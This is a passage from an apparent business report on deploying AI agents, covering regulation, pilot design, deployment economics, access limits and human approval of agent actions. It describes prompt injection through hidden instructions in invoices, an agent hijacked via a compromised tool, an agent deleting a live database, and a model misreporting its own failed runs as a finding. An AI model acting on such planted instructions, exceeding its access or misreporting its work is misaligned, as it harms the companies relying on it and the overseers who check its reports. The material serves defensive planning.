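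Companies can't easily predict the next such order. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and created no licensing requirement, as Just Security points out. But the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Only one withdrawal is on record, so nobody can estimate the yearly probability of another with any confidence.

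The cost of a repeat is easier to estimate. If the accounts-payable agent handles 20,000 invoices a year, a 19-day outage would leave about 1,040 for someone else to process. The agent saves $300,000 a year, so the company would lose about $16,000 of savings. That loss is small if three clerks still know how to pay suppliers, but it could be large if the finance department has let them go and unpaid suppliers stop deliveries.

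The company has several possible substitutes, each with a different weakness.

| Substitute | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same developer | Quick to connect, and often similar in behaviour | A wider order, or the developer's failure, could remove it too |
| Another developer's model | Survives action against one developer | May behave quite differently in the same job |
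| An open model on the company's own servers | The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy | The company must run and secure it, and governments can still restrict its use |
| Employees | Need no model | Slow, and they need practice and access to the systems |

Many leading open models are Chinese. The US framework does not cover open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that this raises new questions about how the administration will treat Chinese developers. A company that picks a Chinese model as its backup could later find it restricted.

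The security team should test the substitute before an outage. In Gray Swan's tests, models differed widely in how often they cheated, so an untested substitute might be far less reliable than the original. Payment limits and other controls outside the model will still work after a switch, but instructions written for one model may not work for another. Staff also need a list of the agent's unfinished tasks when it stops, or the substitute may pay an invoice that the first agent had already paid.

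Several products from different vendors may depend on the same model, so the company should ask each vendor which model it uses and what it would switch to. Brokerages may be required to do this kind of planning. Shadow AI Watch, a small site that follows AI regulation, links agents to FINRA's rule on business continuity plans, which requires firms to prepare for a significant disruption. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also expects firms to recover quickly from disruption, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

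The same preparation helps if the company itself has to stop the agent. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a company that deploys a hiring agent must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and applicants will still expect an answer during the suspension.

### Fixed dates, proposals and spending that fits both

| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Now | GDPR, SEC and FINRA rules; EU bans, staff training and AI notices | In force |
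| End of 2026 | Final EU guidelines on high-risk uses | Promised, and not binding |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, for developers; California's rules on automated decisions, for deployers | Fixed |
| 2 December 2027 | EU deployer duties for the uses in Annex III | Fixed |
| 2 August 2028 | EU deployer duties for the products in Annex I | Fixed |
| No date | NIST's agent standards; changes to Britain's financial framework | Planned |
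| No date | A longer GDPR deadline of 96 hours, for high-risk breaches only | Proposed by the Commission in November 2025 |
| No date | Repeal of the SEC's four-day rule | Requested by US banking groups in May 2025 |

Fixed deadlines can still move, as when the EU postponed its August 2026 deadline by 16 months with less than a month to go. The extra time didn't help a company that had already spent heavily on paperwork, but one that had built better logs could use the logs immediately.

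The safest spending is on measures that help a company comply with current law. A list of agents, with each one's owner, purpose and data, helps a company answer a FINRA examiner today and identify its high-risk uses before 2027. Reliable logs help it meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach and will later satisfy the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs. A tested way to suspend an agent limits the damage from a leak and will be necessary under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Narrower access to data reduces the chance of breaking the GDPR and the number of people to notify after a breach.

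Companies also need proof that they use these controls. An adviser to companies preparing for the AI Act writes for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that they often have gaps in their evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. Many had assumed this was the vendor's job. A company can find its gaps by rehearsing the brokerage's leak with one of its real agents. If staff can't tell by Thursday morning whose data the agent sent, better logging should come before new compliance software.

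## Should a company experiment early or wait?

A company can try out an agent long before it relies on one, so it can choose to deploy now, run a pilot or wait. Current law rarely dictates the timing, because most of it governs how companies use agents, not when they start. A company can also put controls in place early while it holds off on deploying agents.

### What one security team learned from its first attempt

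Reena Pathak, a director of cyber security in critical national infrastructure, described adopting AI early in a frank account for BCS, the British professional body for IT. Her security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, had so many false alarms that its analysts were burning out. The centre gave them a generative AI assistant made for security work to summarise incident tickets, draft reports and analyse threat intelligence. Pathak called the results "meh". Nobody had built the assistant into the team's workflow, written guidelines for it or measured the team's performance beforehand, so analysts used it or ignored it as they liked.

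The second attempt began with a specific problem. The centre's detection rules, which determine what sets off an alarm, had inconsistent names and were hard to search. With the assistant's help, the team cleaned up the rules and began managing them as code, much faster than by hand. It then assigned two people to build agents full-time. One system investigates incidents, another maintains the detection rules, and a third turns threat intelligence into searches for attackers. The agents produced useful output within a few weeks, but the team ran them alongside people for a couple of months before trusting them.

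The team's experience supports the claim that staff learn by experimenting. The team learned that its own records and habits limited what AI could do, which no product demonstration would have shown. The failure also did little harm because the first assistant only produced text, whereas an agent with authority to close alarms might have closed a real one.

The account is still weak evidence that experimenting early helps a company. Pathak led the project, generalised and anonymised the details, and published no measurements of the improvement. A team that gave up after a "meh" first attempt would also have less reason to publish an account.

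### Can security shape the design by joining early?

Pathak's team chose its agents' tools and permissions itself, so it could build in controls from the start. Fixed checks run before any AI-driven decision, and the system gives each detection a confidence score. For high-risk actions, such as recommending that someone call out a colleague, the team required written reasons and a period in which the agents ran in parallel with people.

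Some security teams fear the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to other software, because it gives agents more connections. Gary Phipps, the security-vendor executive, argues in SC Media that MCP also puts agents' requests in a form the company can inspect, log and block. A company gets that benefit only if its agents' connections pass through a point it controls, which is easier to require before many departments have connected agents in different ways.

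Neither source compares companies where security joined early with those where it joined late. The claim is based on one team's experience and the reasonable assumption that changing a finished system takes more work than changing a plan. Phipps also gives no figures to support his prediction that companies building with agents today will dominate the next decade.

### Does a ban push employees into unapproved use?

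There is little direct evidence that bans drive AI use out of sight. In an answer published by the research firm Gartner, an unnamed practitioner describes an organisation that doesn't allow ChatGPT but where many cyber defence staff use it on their own devices. The ban may not have caused this, since the organisation encourages its staff to experiment and some might have used ChatGPT at home anyway.

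The surveys of employees' AI use don't compare similar firms with and without bans. In the AWS interviews, which come closest to such a comparison, some teams stopped asking for approval because it was slow. This suggests that delay can have the same effect as a ban.

A ban probably reduces AI use and hides some of what remains. Suppose 100 employees use a chatbot at work, and after a ban 70 stop and 30 switch to personal accounts. The company can't see what those 30 paste into the chatbot. It may be better off if they work in marketing, but worse off if they handle customer records. IBM's cost figure for unapproved use can't show whether a ban leaves a company better off, because it covers only organisations that had a breach.

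Agents are easier to ban than chatbots in one respect, because an agent needs access to the company's systems, while anyone with a phone can type text into a chatbot. The company can refuse to issue access tokens and block unknown software from connecting to its accounts. This works less well against a browser agent that acts through an employee's own login, because its actions appear in the accounting system as those of an ordinary user.

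The practitioner's organisation also gives everyone an approved tool, Microsoft's Copilot. Employees who want a special licence must first complete about three hours of training, which stresses that they remain responsible for the output. Some staff still use ChatGPT on their own devices, but Copilot gives them an option that the company can monitor.

### What a company can gain by waiting

AI tools are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of remote-work projects on which human judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index was new, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Part of the gain may have come from better software around the models. A company that waited would have started with a much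 more capable agent, but it would still have fallen short of professional quality on most projects.

A company that waits for better models has no clear point at which to stop, because next year's models will probably be better too. Waiting for standards has a similar problem, since NIST has given no date for a finished standard on agents. A company that wants to wait should therefore name the event it is waiting for and set a date to reconsider.

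Other companies' failures can also make a later start safer. Railway introduced its 48-hour undo period only after the PocketOS deletion, so a company that connected an agent to Railway a month later had a protection that PocketOS lacked. But most failures never become public, and a company can't tell from failures in other companies' systems whether an agent will misread its invoices.

The strongest reason to wait is that some commitments are hard to undo. A company can cancel a subscription within a month, but it can't quickly rehire clerks who knew which suppliers send confusing invoices. It also can't recover the money it spent connecting an agent to its accounting system and retraining staff.

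Waiting also costs money. In the invented accounts-payable example, the agent with its payment hold brings a net benefit of $229,000 a year, so each month of delay costs about $19,000 if the agent works as well as the company expects.

### The wait-and-see argument

The economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn made the case for delay in a 2003 article on security spending. They used real options theory, which treats the ability to postpone an investment as something valuable that a company gives up when it commits. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues restate the original example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015).

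A company is considering whether to hire security consultants for a year at a nonrefundable fee of $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. After one month, the company will know which figure is right. It can still hire the consultants then, but it will pay the same fee for the remaining 11 months.

| | If savings are $200,000 a month | If savings are $40,000 a month | Average |
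|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | Gain of $1.4 million | Loss of $520,000 | $440,000 |
| Wait a month, then decide | Gain of $1.2 million | Don't hire: $0 | $600,000 |

Waiting is worth $160,000 more than hiring now, even though hiring now has a positive average gain. By waiting, the company gives up a month of savings in the good case but avoids a $520,000 mistake in the bad one.

The value of waiting depends on how uncertain the outcome is and how hard the decision is to reverse. Suppose the consultants would refund the unused months. The company could then hire them immediately and cancel after a month if the savings were low. Its average gain would be about $678,000, more than it would gain by waiting. A security leader therefore has less reason to wait after negotiating a monthly contract instead of an annual one.

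Better information also weakens the case for waiting. If the company could learn from other companies' experience at the outset which figure was right, it would hire immediately in the good case and never in the bad one, for an average of $700,000. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues argue that sharing security information would lead companies to invest sooner.

Gordon (2007) told a US House subcommittee, in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, that it is often best to defer certain security investments because their benefits are hard to estimate. But he warned against using that difficulty as an excuse for not making estimates.

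The argument is about delaying the purchase of protection, which leaves a company exposed to attack. Delaying an agent avoids the agent's risks, so waiting is safer for agents than for the purchases the economists had in mind. However, it is not safe to delay controls on an agent that is already running. In the consultants example, a month without protection costs at most $200,000, but the accounts-payable agent could lose $5 million in a single payment run.

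A more serious difference is how the company learns. The company in the example finds out the truth by waiting, because attacks arrive whether or not it has hired anyone. A company without an agent can wait a year and still not know how one would handle its invoices, because it has to run a trial to learn that.

### The model behind "pilot early, commit late"

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds a third option, running a trial, to the choice between committing and waiting. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject. Readers can check the mathematics, so the main concern is that his financial interest may have influenced what he left out of the model.

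The model has two periods. At the start, a company takes one of three actions:

- **Deploy:** pay the full cost now and earn benefits immediately. The installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI.
- **Pilot:** pay a smaller cost to build up the company's own ability to use AI, with no operating benefit yet. In the second period, deploy only if it is profitable.
- **Wait:** pay nothing and learn nothing about the company's own use. In the second period, deploy only if it is profitable.

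An installed system's modularity is the share of later improvement that it captures. Modularity is high if staff can replace the model without rebuilding the connections and checks around it. A system with a modularity of 0.2 captures a fifth of the improvement.

In each period, the benefit from using AI is the company's ability multiplied by the AI's capability. In Tewari's example, the company's ability starts at 0.8, and the AI's capability is 1 today and expected to be 1.8 in the second period. Full deployment costs 2.

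A company that deploys now earns 0.8 in the first period, and its ability rises to 1 through practice. With low modularity, its system captures a fifth of the expected improvement of 0.8, which brings the system's capability to 1.16. The model reduces second-period benefits by 5% because they come later, leaving 1.102. The total is 0.8 + 1.102 − 2, or −0.098. With a modularity of 0.8, capability reaches 1.64 and the total is 0.358.

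| Action | Value at modularity 0.2 | Value at modularity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −0.098 | 0.358 |
| Pilot | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Wait | 0.014 | 0.014 |

In the model, the best choice is therefore a pilot when modularity is below about 0.48 and immediate deployment when it is above that.

The pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's ability from 0.8 to 1.2. A company that runs the pilot can profit from deploying later if AI's capability exceeds about 1.67, compared with 2.5 for a company that only waits. Under the model's assumptions about how uncertain progress is, capability exceeds 1.67 in about 57% of cases and 2.5 in about 5%.

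A pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. In the example, the learning is worth about 0.223, nearly twice the cost. The result depends on how fast AI improves. If the expected capability is only 1.4, the pilot is worth −0.103 and waiting is worth 0, so waiting is better. If the expected capability is 2.4 and modularity is low, the pilot is worth 0.726, while deploying is worth only 0.016. Faster progress can therefore make AI more valuable and also strengthen the case against committing to today's system.

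Tewari calls the inputs illustrative and chose them to show cases where different actions are best. They aren't estimates of any company's costs or returns. A company can use the model to find out what a decision depends on, but it would need its own figures to learn which action is best.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out security losses. It also assumes that the most a company can lose on a pilot is what the pilot costs, which is false if the pilot can reach production systems, the live systems the business depends on. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was working in a test environment.

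Suppose one unit in the model is worth $100,000. Full deployment then costs $200,000, the pilot costs $12,000, and the pilot is worth about $10,300 more than waiting. If the pilot also has a 0.5% chance of causing a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $25,000, and waiting becomes the better choice. A chance of about 0.2%, or one in 500, would be enough to cancel the pilot's advantage.

Ending a pilot doesn't undo a leak. An agent that only reads real customer records can still send them to a stranger. A company can cap a pilot's downside only by removing live credentials and sensitive data before the pilot starts.

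The model also assumes that the company is risk neutral, so its conclusions depend only on average results and not on whether the company could survive a severe loss. It simplifies competition too. Tewari notes only briefly that rivals can make delay more costly, which would favour earlier deployment.

The model also leaves out part of a pilot's value. It assumes that a company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. In practice, as Tewari acknowledges, a pilot may also reveal whether the proposed use works at all. A company can use the reasoning in the consultants example to estimate what that information is worth.

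Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the accounts-payable agent will suit its invoices. Installing it costs $100,000, which the company can't recover. A two-month pilot would delay about $38,000 in benefits if the agent works, which costs $23,000 on average. But it would also avoid a 40% chance of wasting the $100,000, which saves $40,000 on average. So the company should pay up to about $17,000 for the pilot. If installation cost only $60,000, the pilot would be worth about $1,000, and the company might as well start with a narrow deployment that it could cancel.

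This calculation assumes that the pilot gives the right answer. It also leaves out any damage an unsuitable agent would do before the company noticed. Including that damage would make the pilot more valuable.

### Are agents good enough to be worth deploying now?

A company loses savings by waiting only if agents can already do the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

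*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, published in October, in which the leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The paper counts 65% as a failure because every attempt would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria, so 65% doesn't mean they did 65% of the work.

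Somebody has to check the results an AI agent reports. For example, in a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

An imperfect agent can still save time. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report from scratch. If checking and repairing an agent's draft takes six hours, the company saves four. If it takes eleven, the company loses one. Epoch's scores measure the quality of the output, not the time needed to fix it, so a company can't use them to tell these cases apart.

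Epoch's results also may not apply to paying invoices. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Matching invoices to purchase orders is more like making a basic chart than planning research, although disputed invoices still need judgement.

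The two rounds also show that the gains from a short wait can be hard to predict. Anthropic's top score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The rounds may not be strictly comparable, but a company that waits for its supplier's next model can't be sure it will be better at the company's own work.

For most companies, this evidence favours a small pilot on a well-defined task over wide deployment or waiting. A company that can't separate a pilot from its live systems should wait until it can.

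### How to design a useful pilot

A pilot needs a question that the company can answer from the results. A pilot meant to "see what agents can do for finance" would repeat the mistake Pathak's team made with its first assistant. The table gives a more specific plan for the accounts-payable agent, again with invented figures.

| Part of the plan | Accounts-payable pilot |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent draft payments for repeat invoices with fewer than one error in 1,000, and is checking a draft quicker than preparing one? |
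| Authority | Read copies of invoices and supplier records; write drafts to a separate queue; no password or token for any live system |
| Cost limit | $17,000, including staff time |
| Measures | Wrong drafts, minutes spent checking, successful test attacks, total cost |
| End date | Eight weeks after the start |
| Expand if | There are no wrong drafts, checking takes less than half the time of preparing a payment, and the payment hold stops every test attack that fools the agent |
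| Stop if | The agent reaches anything outside the pilot, the money runs out, or the end date arrives and the agent has not met the conditions for expanding |

The team should measure the clerks' speed and error rate before the pilot starts. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether an agent that makes one error in 800 invoices is better or worse than the clerks it would replace. During the pilot, the clerks continue to pay every invoice. Staff, or a simple program that matches amounts and account numbers, should compare the agent's drafts with what the clerks did. Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so a model's grades could make the agent look too good.

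The team can set the experiment's end date from the question it wants to answer. By the statistical rule for runs without errors, it needs about 3,000 correct drafts to be reasonably sure that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. A company with 20,000 suitable invoices a year receives that many in about eight weeks. A single wrong draft in 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about one in 630, and the company would have to collect more data or accept a weaker result.

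Only about three real malicious invoices would arrive in eight weeks, so the security team should add its own test invoices with hidden instructions. It should also run the payment hold on a copy of the payment system to see whether the hold catches the invoices that fool the agent.

The plan limits what the agent can do by withholding credentials rather than by giving it instructions. Before the agent starts work, someone should search for passwords and tokens, including forgotten ones, on every computer and in every folder it can reach. The team should also replace real bank details with invented ones, giving each real number the same replacement everywhere it appears, so the agent can still check whether an invoice matches the supplier record.

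Staff time may be the largest cost. Pathak considers protected time the biggest factor in the team's success, but two full-time employees for two months would probably cost more than $17,000. A company can justify spending more if the lessons will help with other agents. Tewari recommends using pilots to answer questions that are likely to matter even after the model changes, such as who owns the workflow, which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure quality. Test invoices and a clean supplier list will be useful with any model, but instructions tuned to one model may not be.

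Before they see any results, the finance director and the security leader should agree on the conditions for expanding or stopping the pilot. Otherwise, a team that has spent eight weeks on the agent will be tempted to explain away its errors or ask for another month. Tewari warns that a pilot without such conditions can turn into a recurring cost. If the agent meets them, the company still has to decide what authority to add first, since a pilot that only drafted payments provides no evidence about how the agent would handle live ones. If the agent fails, the team should delete the agent's account and tokens the same day so that the next agent can't find them.

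## How much authority should agents be given?

A successful pilot shows that an agent can do a job, but the company still has to decide how much the agent may do on its own. More authority usually makes an agent more useful and its failures more expensive. How much authority a company can give an agent depends partly on how well it can contain a failure. An economic model from April 2026 describes this relationship.

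### Why a better agent can justify less use

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Deployment is an index, so a level of 2 means twice as much use as a level of 1. The best choice depends on three quantities:

- Capability (θ) is how productive each unit of deployed AI is.
- Readiness (μ) is the value that the company's own preparation adds to each unit, for example through better-organised processes.
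- Breach severity (λ) is how much damage a successful attack does, given the company's access controls and other containment.

Each unit of deployment brings a benefit of θ + μ, though coordination costs rise as deployment widens. Each unit also gives attackers another way in and adds to the damage they can do. The company can buy defences that make a breach less likely. If λθ is 1 or less, defences cost more than they save, and the expected damage is λθ per unit. If λθ is above 1, the company buys them, and damage and defence together cost 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit. Subtracting the security cost from the benefit gives the optimal deployment:

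- θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), when λθ is above 1
- μ + θ(1 − λ), otherwise

The formulas hold as long as λ is less than μ + 1. The table applies them with readiness fixed at 2.

| Capability θ | Severity λ | Benefit per unit | Security cost per unit | Optimal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.83 | 2.17 |

When capability (θ) rises from 0.5 to 2, each unit's benefit grows by 1.5 but its security cost grows by 2, so the company cuts deployment from 1.5 to 1.0. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It occurs only when λ is above 1, and it ends when θ reaches λ. After that, benefits grow faster than security costs, and at a capability of 8 the company deploys 3.0. Profit also falls and then rises. With these figures, upgrading from a capability of 0.5 raises profit only if the new system's capability is above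 4.5.

The last row shows the effect of better containment. Suppose the company splits its customer records so that no agent can reach more than a fraction of them, which cuts λ from 2 to 1. Optimal deployment more than doubles, from 1.0 to about 2.17. The company accepts a higher chance of a breach (71% instead of 50%) because a breach now does less damage for each unit deployed. Its total expected damage rises from 2.0 to about 3.1 because it uses much more AI, but its profit rises from 0.5 to about 2.4.

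These results depend on the assumption that companies give more capable agents more authority. In Choi's main model, doubling an agent's capability also doubles its authority. If the company holds authority fixed, the paradox disappears. In the example, if a company upgraded its agents' capability from 0.5 to 2 without increasing their authority, its security cost would stay at 1 per unit and its optimal deployment would rise from 1.5 to 3.0.

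That result somewhat overstates the value of access limits, because in the model the company gets the full benefit of the better agent even when the agent gets no new access. A real agent that can't open the supplier records is less useful for paying suppliers. The model shows why containment is valuable, but not how much usefulness a particular limit removes.

Choi's numbers are illustrations, and nobody has tested the paradox on real companies. The model uses average losses, so it does not account for whether a company could survive a severe one. Its main results include only the company's own losses. If each breach also cost customers and other outsiders half as much as it cost the company, the best level of deployment for society at θ = 2 and λ = 2 would fall from 1.0 to about 0.1.

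### How much access agents have now

Many companies seem to give agents more access than their tasks require. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary, and 79% believed that agents create new, hard-to-monitor routes into systems. Only 22% said their organisations applied access rules to agents very consistently.

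The survey collected 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The 74% is the share of respondents who gave that opinion, not the share of agents with too much access, and it doesn't show that anyone checked the agents' permissions.

Other vendor-backed surveys have similar findings. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 33% of organisations in EMA's survey for Cequence gave agents "least-privilege" access, the minimum a task requires. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In that survey, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.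 None of these surveys shows that more capable agents get more access, so they don't establish Choi's assumption, as Choi acknowledges.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May 2026 with two US agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The paper sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The accounts payable examples are this report's own.

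| Category | What goes wrong | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | It can change bank details as well as pay |
| Design and configuration | The company sets up permissions or connections badly | The payment system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | It creates a supplier record to clear an overdue invoice |
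| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | It relies on another agent's false report that a supplier is genuine |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action or say who answers for it | Three agents handled a wrong payment, and each log covers only part of it |

The risks can combine. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access again. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account made every change.

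The agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting with clearly defined tasks, adding access and independence in stages, and withdrawing both after failures. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

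The agencies' advice is expert judgement, and they report no trials showing that organisations that follow it lose less. It does fit the incident records, in which wrong targets and unchecked authority caused most of the real-world harm. The agencies don't say how large a loss a "low-risk" task may cause, so each company has to set that limit based on its own risk appetite.

### Sorting tasks by severity and reversibility

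The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company can begin with impact and reversibility, because its evidence on likelihood is usually the weakest. The table below classifies five tasks by those two criteria.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | The agent acts alone, and staff check samples. Tasks: summarising documents, correcting customers' addresses | The agent acts alone on routine cases, with a limit on volume. Task: answering customers' emails |
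| **Large loss** | A person approves each action, and staff have tested recovery. Task: changing live software | The agent only drafts, unless fixed limits make the possible loss small. Task: releasing payments |

A loss counts as large if the agent could lose more than the board's limit before somebody stopped it. The typical loss is a poor guide because one wrong email costs little, but 10,000 identical ones may cost a lot. An action counts as easy to undo only if staff have actually undone it quickly enough to prevent serious harm, a test that PocketOS's backups would have failed.

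The next table gives the controls for each task. The amounts are invented.

| Task | Access limit | Approval | Log | Stop mechanism | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents | Read one folder with no confidential files; send nothing outside the company | Folder's owner approves access once | Files opened, summaries produced, who received them | Remove access to the folder | Plant a false summary, then find and correct every copy |
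| Correct customers' addresses | Edit the address field only, up to 50 records an hour | A person approves larger batches | Old address, new address, reason for the change | Withdraw permission to edit | Restore 100 changed records on a test copy |
| Answer customers' emails | Read only the record of the customer who wrote; no attachments | A person approves refunds and promises | Email received, records opened, reply sent | Hold all outgoing replies | Trace everyone who received a planted wrong answer and draft a correction |
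| Change live software | One system, through a credential that expires after each change; no access to backups | A person sees the expected effect and approves each change | Command, state before and after, approver | Cancel the credential and block further changes | Restore the old version and data from a separate backup |
| Release payments | Existing suppliers; no power to change bank details; $10,000 a payment and $100,000 a day | A person approves payments above a limit or to a changed account | Invoice, bank account, amount, approver | Block the agent's account in the payment system and hold queued payments | Recall a test payment, and pay a day's invoices without the agent |

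The agent must not be able to edit these logs or change its own limits. The agencies also recommend that the people who design or run a system decide when it needs approval, instead of leaving that choice to the agent.

Limits can move a task to a safer part of the table, as the $100,000 daily limit does for the accounts-payable agent. If the payment system also holds every payment for 24 hours, staff can cancel a mistaken payment before any money leaves. Access can also make a task riskier. Summarising documents belongs with the riskier tasks if the agent can read customers' bank details, because nobody can undo a leak.

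The table allows more than the agencies advise. Read literally, their advice rules out letting agents change live software or release payments, even with limits. The agencies also write for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure can endanger the public. An ordinary company may reasonably accept more risk, but its finance director should record the reasons and the largest possible loss before the agent pays anyone.

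### Do people read what they approve?

The controls for live software depend on a person's approval, but people often approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

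Anthropic was promoting an automated check to replace these approval requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic adds that users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most requests are probably safe.

Research from outside Anthropic supports the general finding. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without a prompt. In 31, the request didn't make the effect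 clear, for example because it named a program without showing what the program would do.

Rules set in advance don't necessarily stop agents from exceeding their task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". Those who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the seven improper actions, 20 percentage points below the group that decided on each action and 15 below the group that used the automated reviewer.

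Of their 140 rules, 114 postponed the decision by requiring the agent to ask first. People approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead in this group. The tasks were personal, such as email and travel, and the three set-ups differed in several ways, so a company could get different results. Still, how well an "ask" rule protects a company depends on how reliably the person asked rejects improper actions.

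### How to make approval work better

An agent's requests for permission can show people what an action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, so a clerk who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

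Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
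| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The improvement in the last step, from a full log to a statement of the consequence, may be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Real reviewers also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which may make them less alert.

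More informative approval requests take longer to review and lead people to refuse more legitimate actions. If a company used the most informative version for all 20,000 invoices a year, and the experiment's rates applied, its clerks would spend about 94 more hours on approvals than with the short description and refuse about 1,170 more legitimate payments. Using it for only the 500 riskiest invoices would add a little over two hours and about 29 such refusals. A company should therefore reserve approval for the few cases where a person's judgement matters.

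Automated checks can handle many of the others. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of those it allowed. But the testers were reviewing a stream of routine commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Neither people nor automated checks are reliable enough to be the only protection against a severe loss. Even with the best approval request in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Requiring approval makes a bad payment less likely, and a daily limit in the payment system caps the loss when someone approves one anyway.

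### Do strict limits destroy the benefit?

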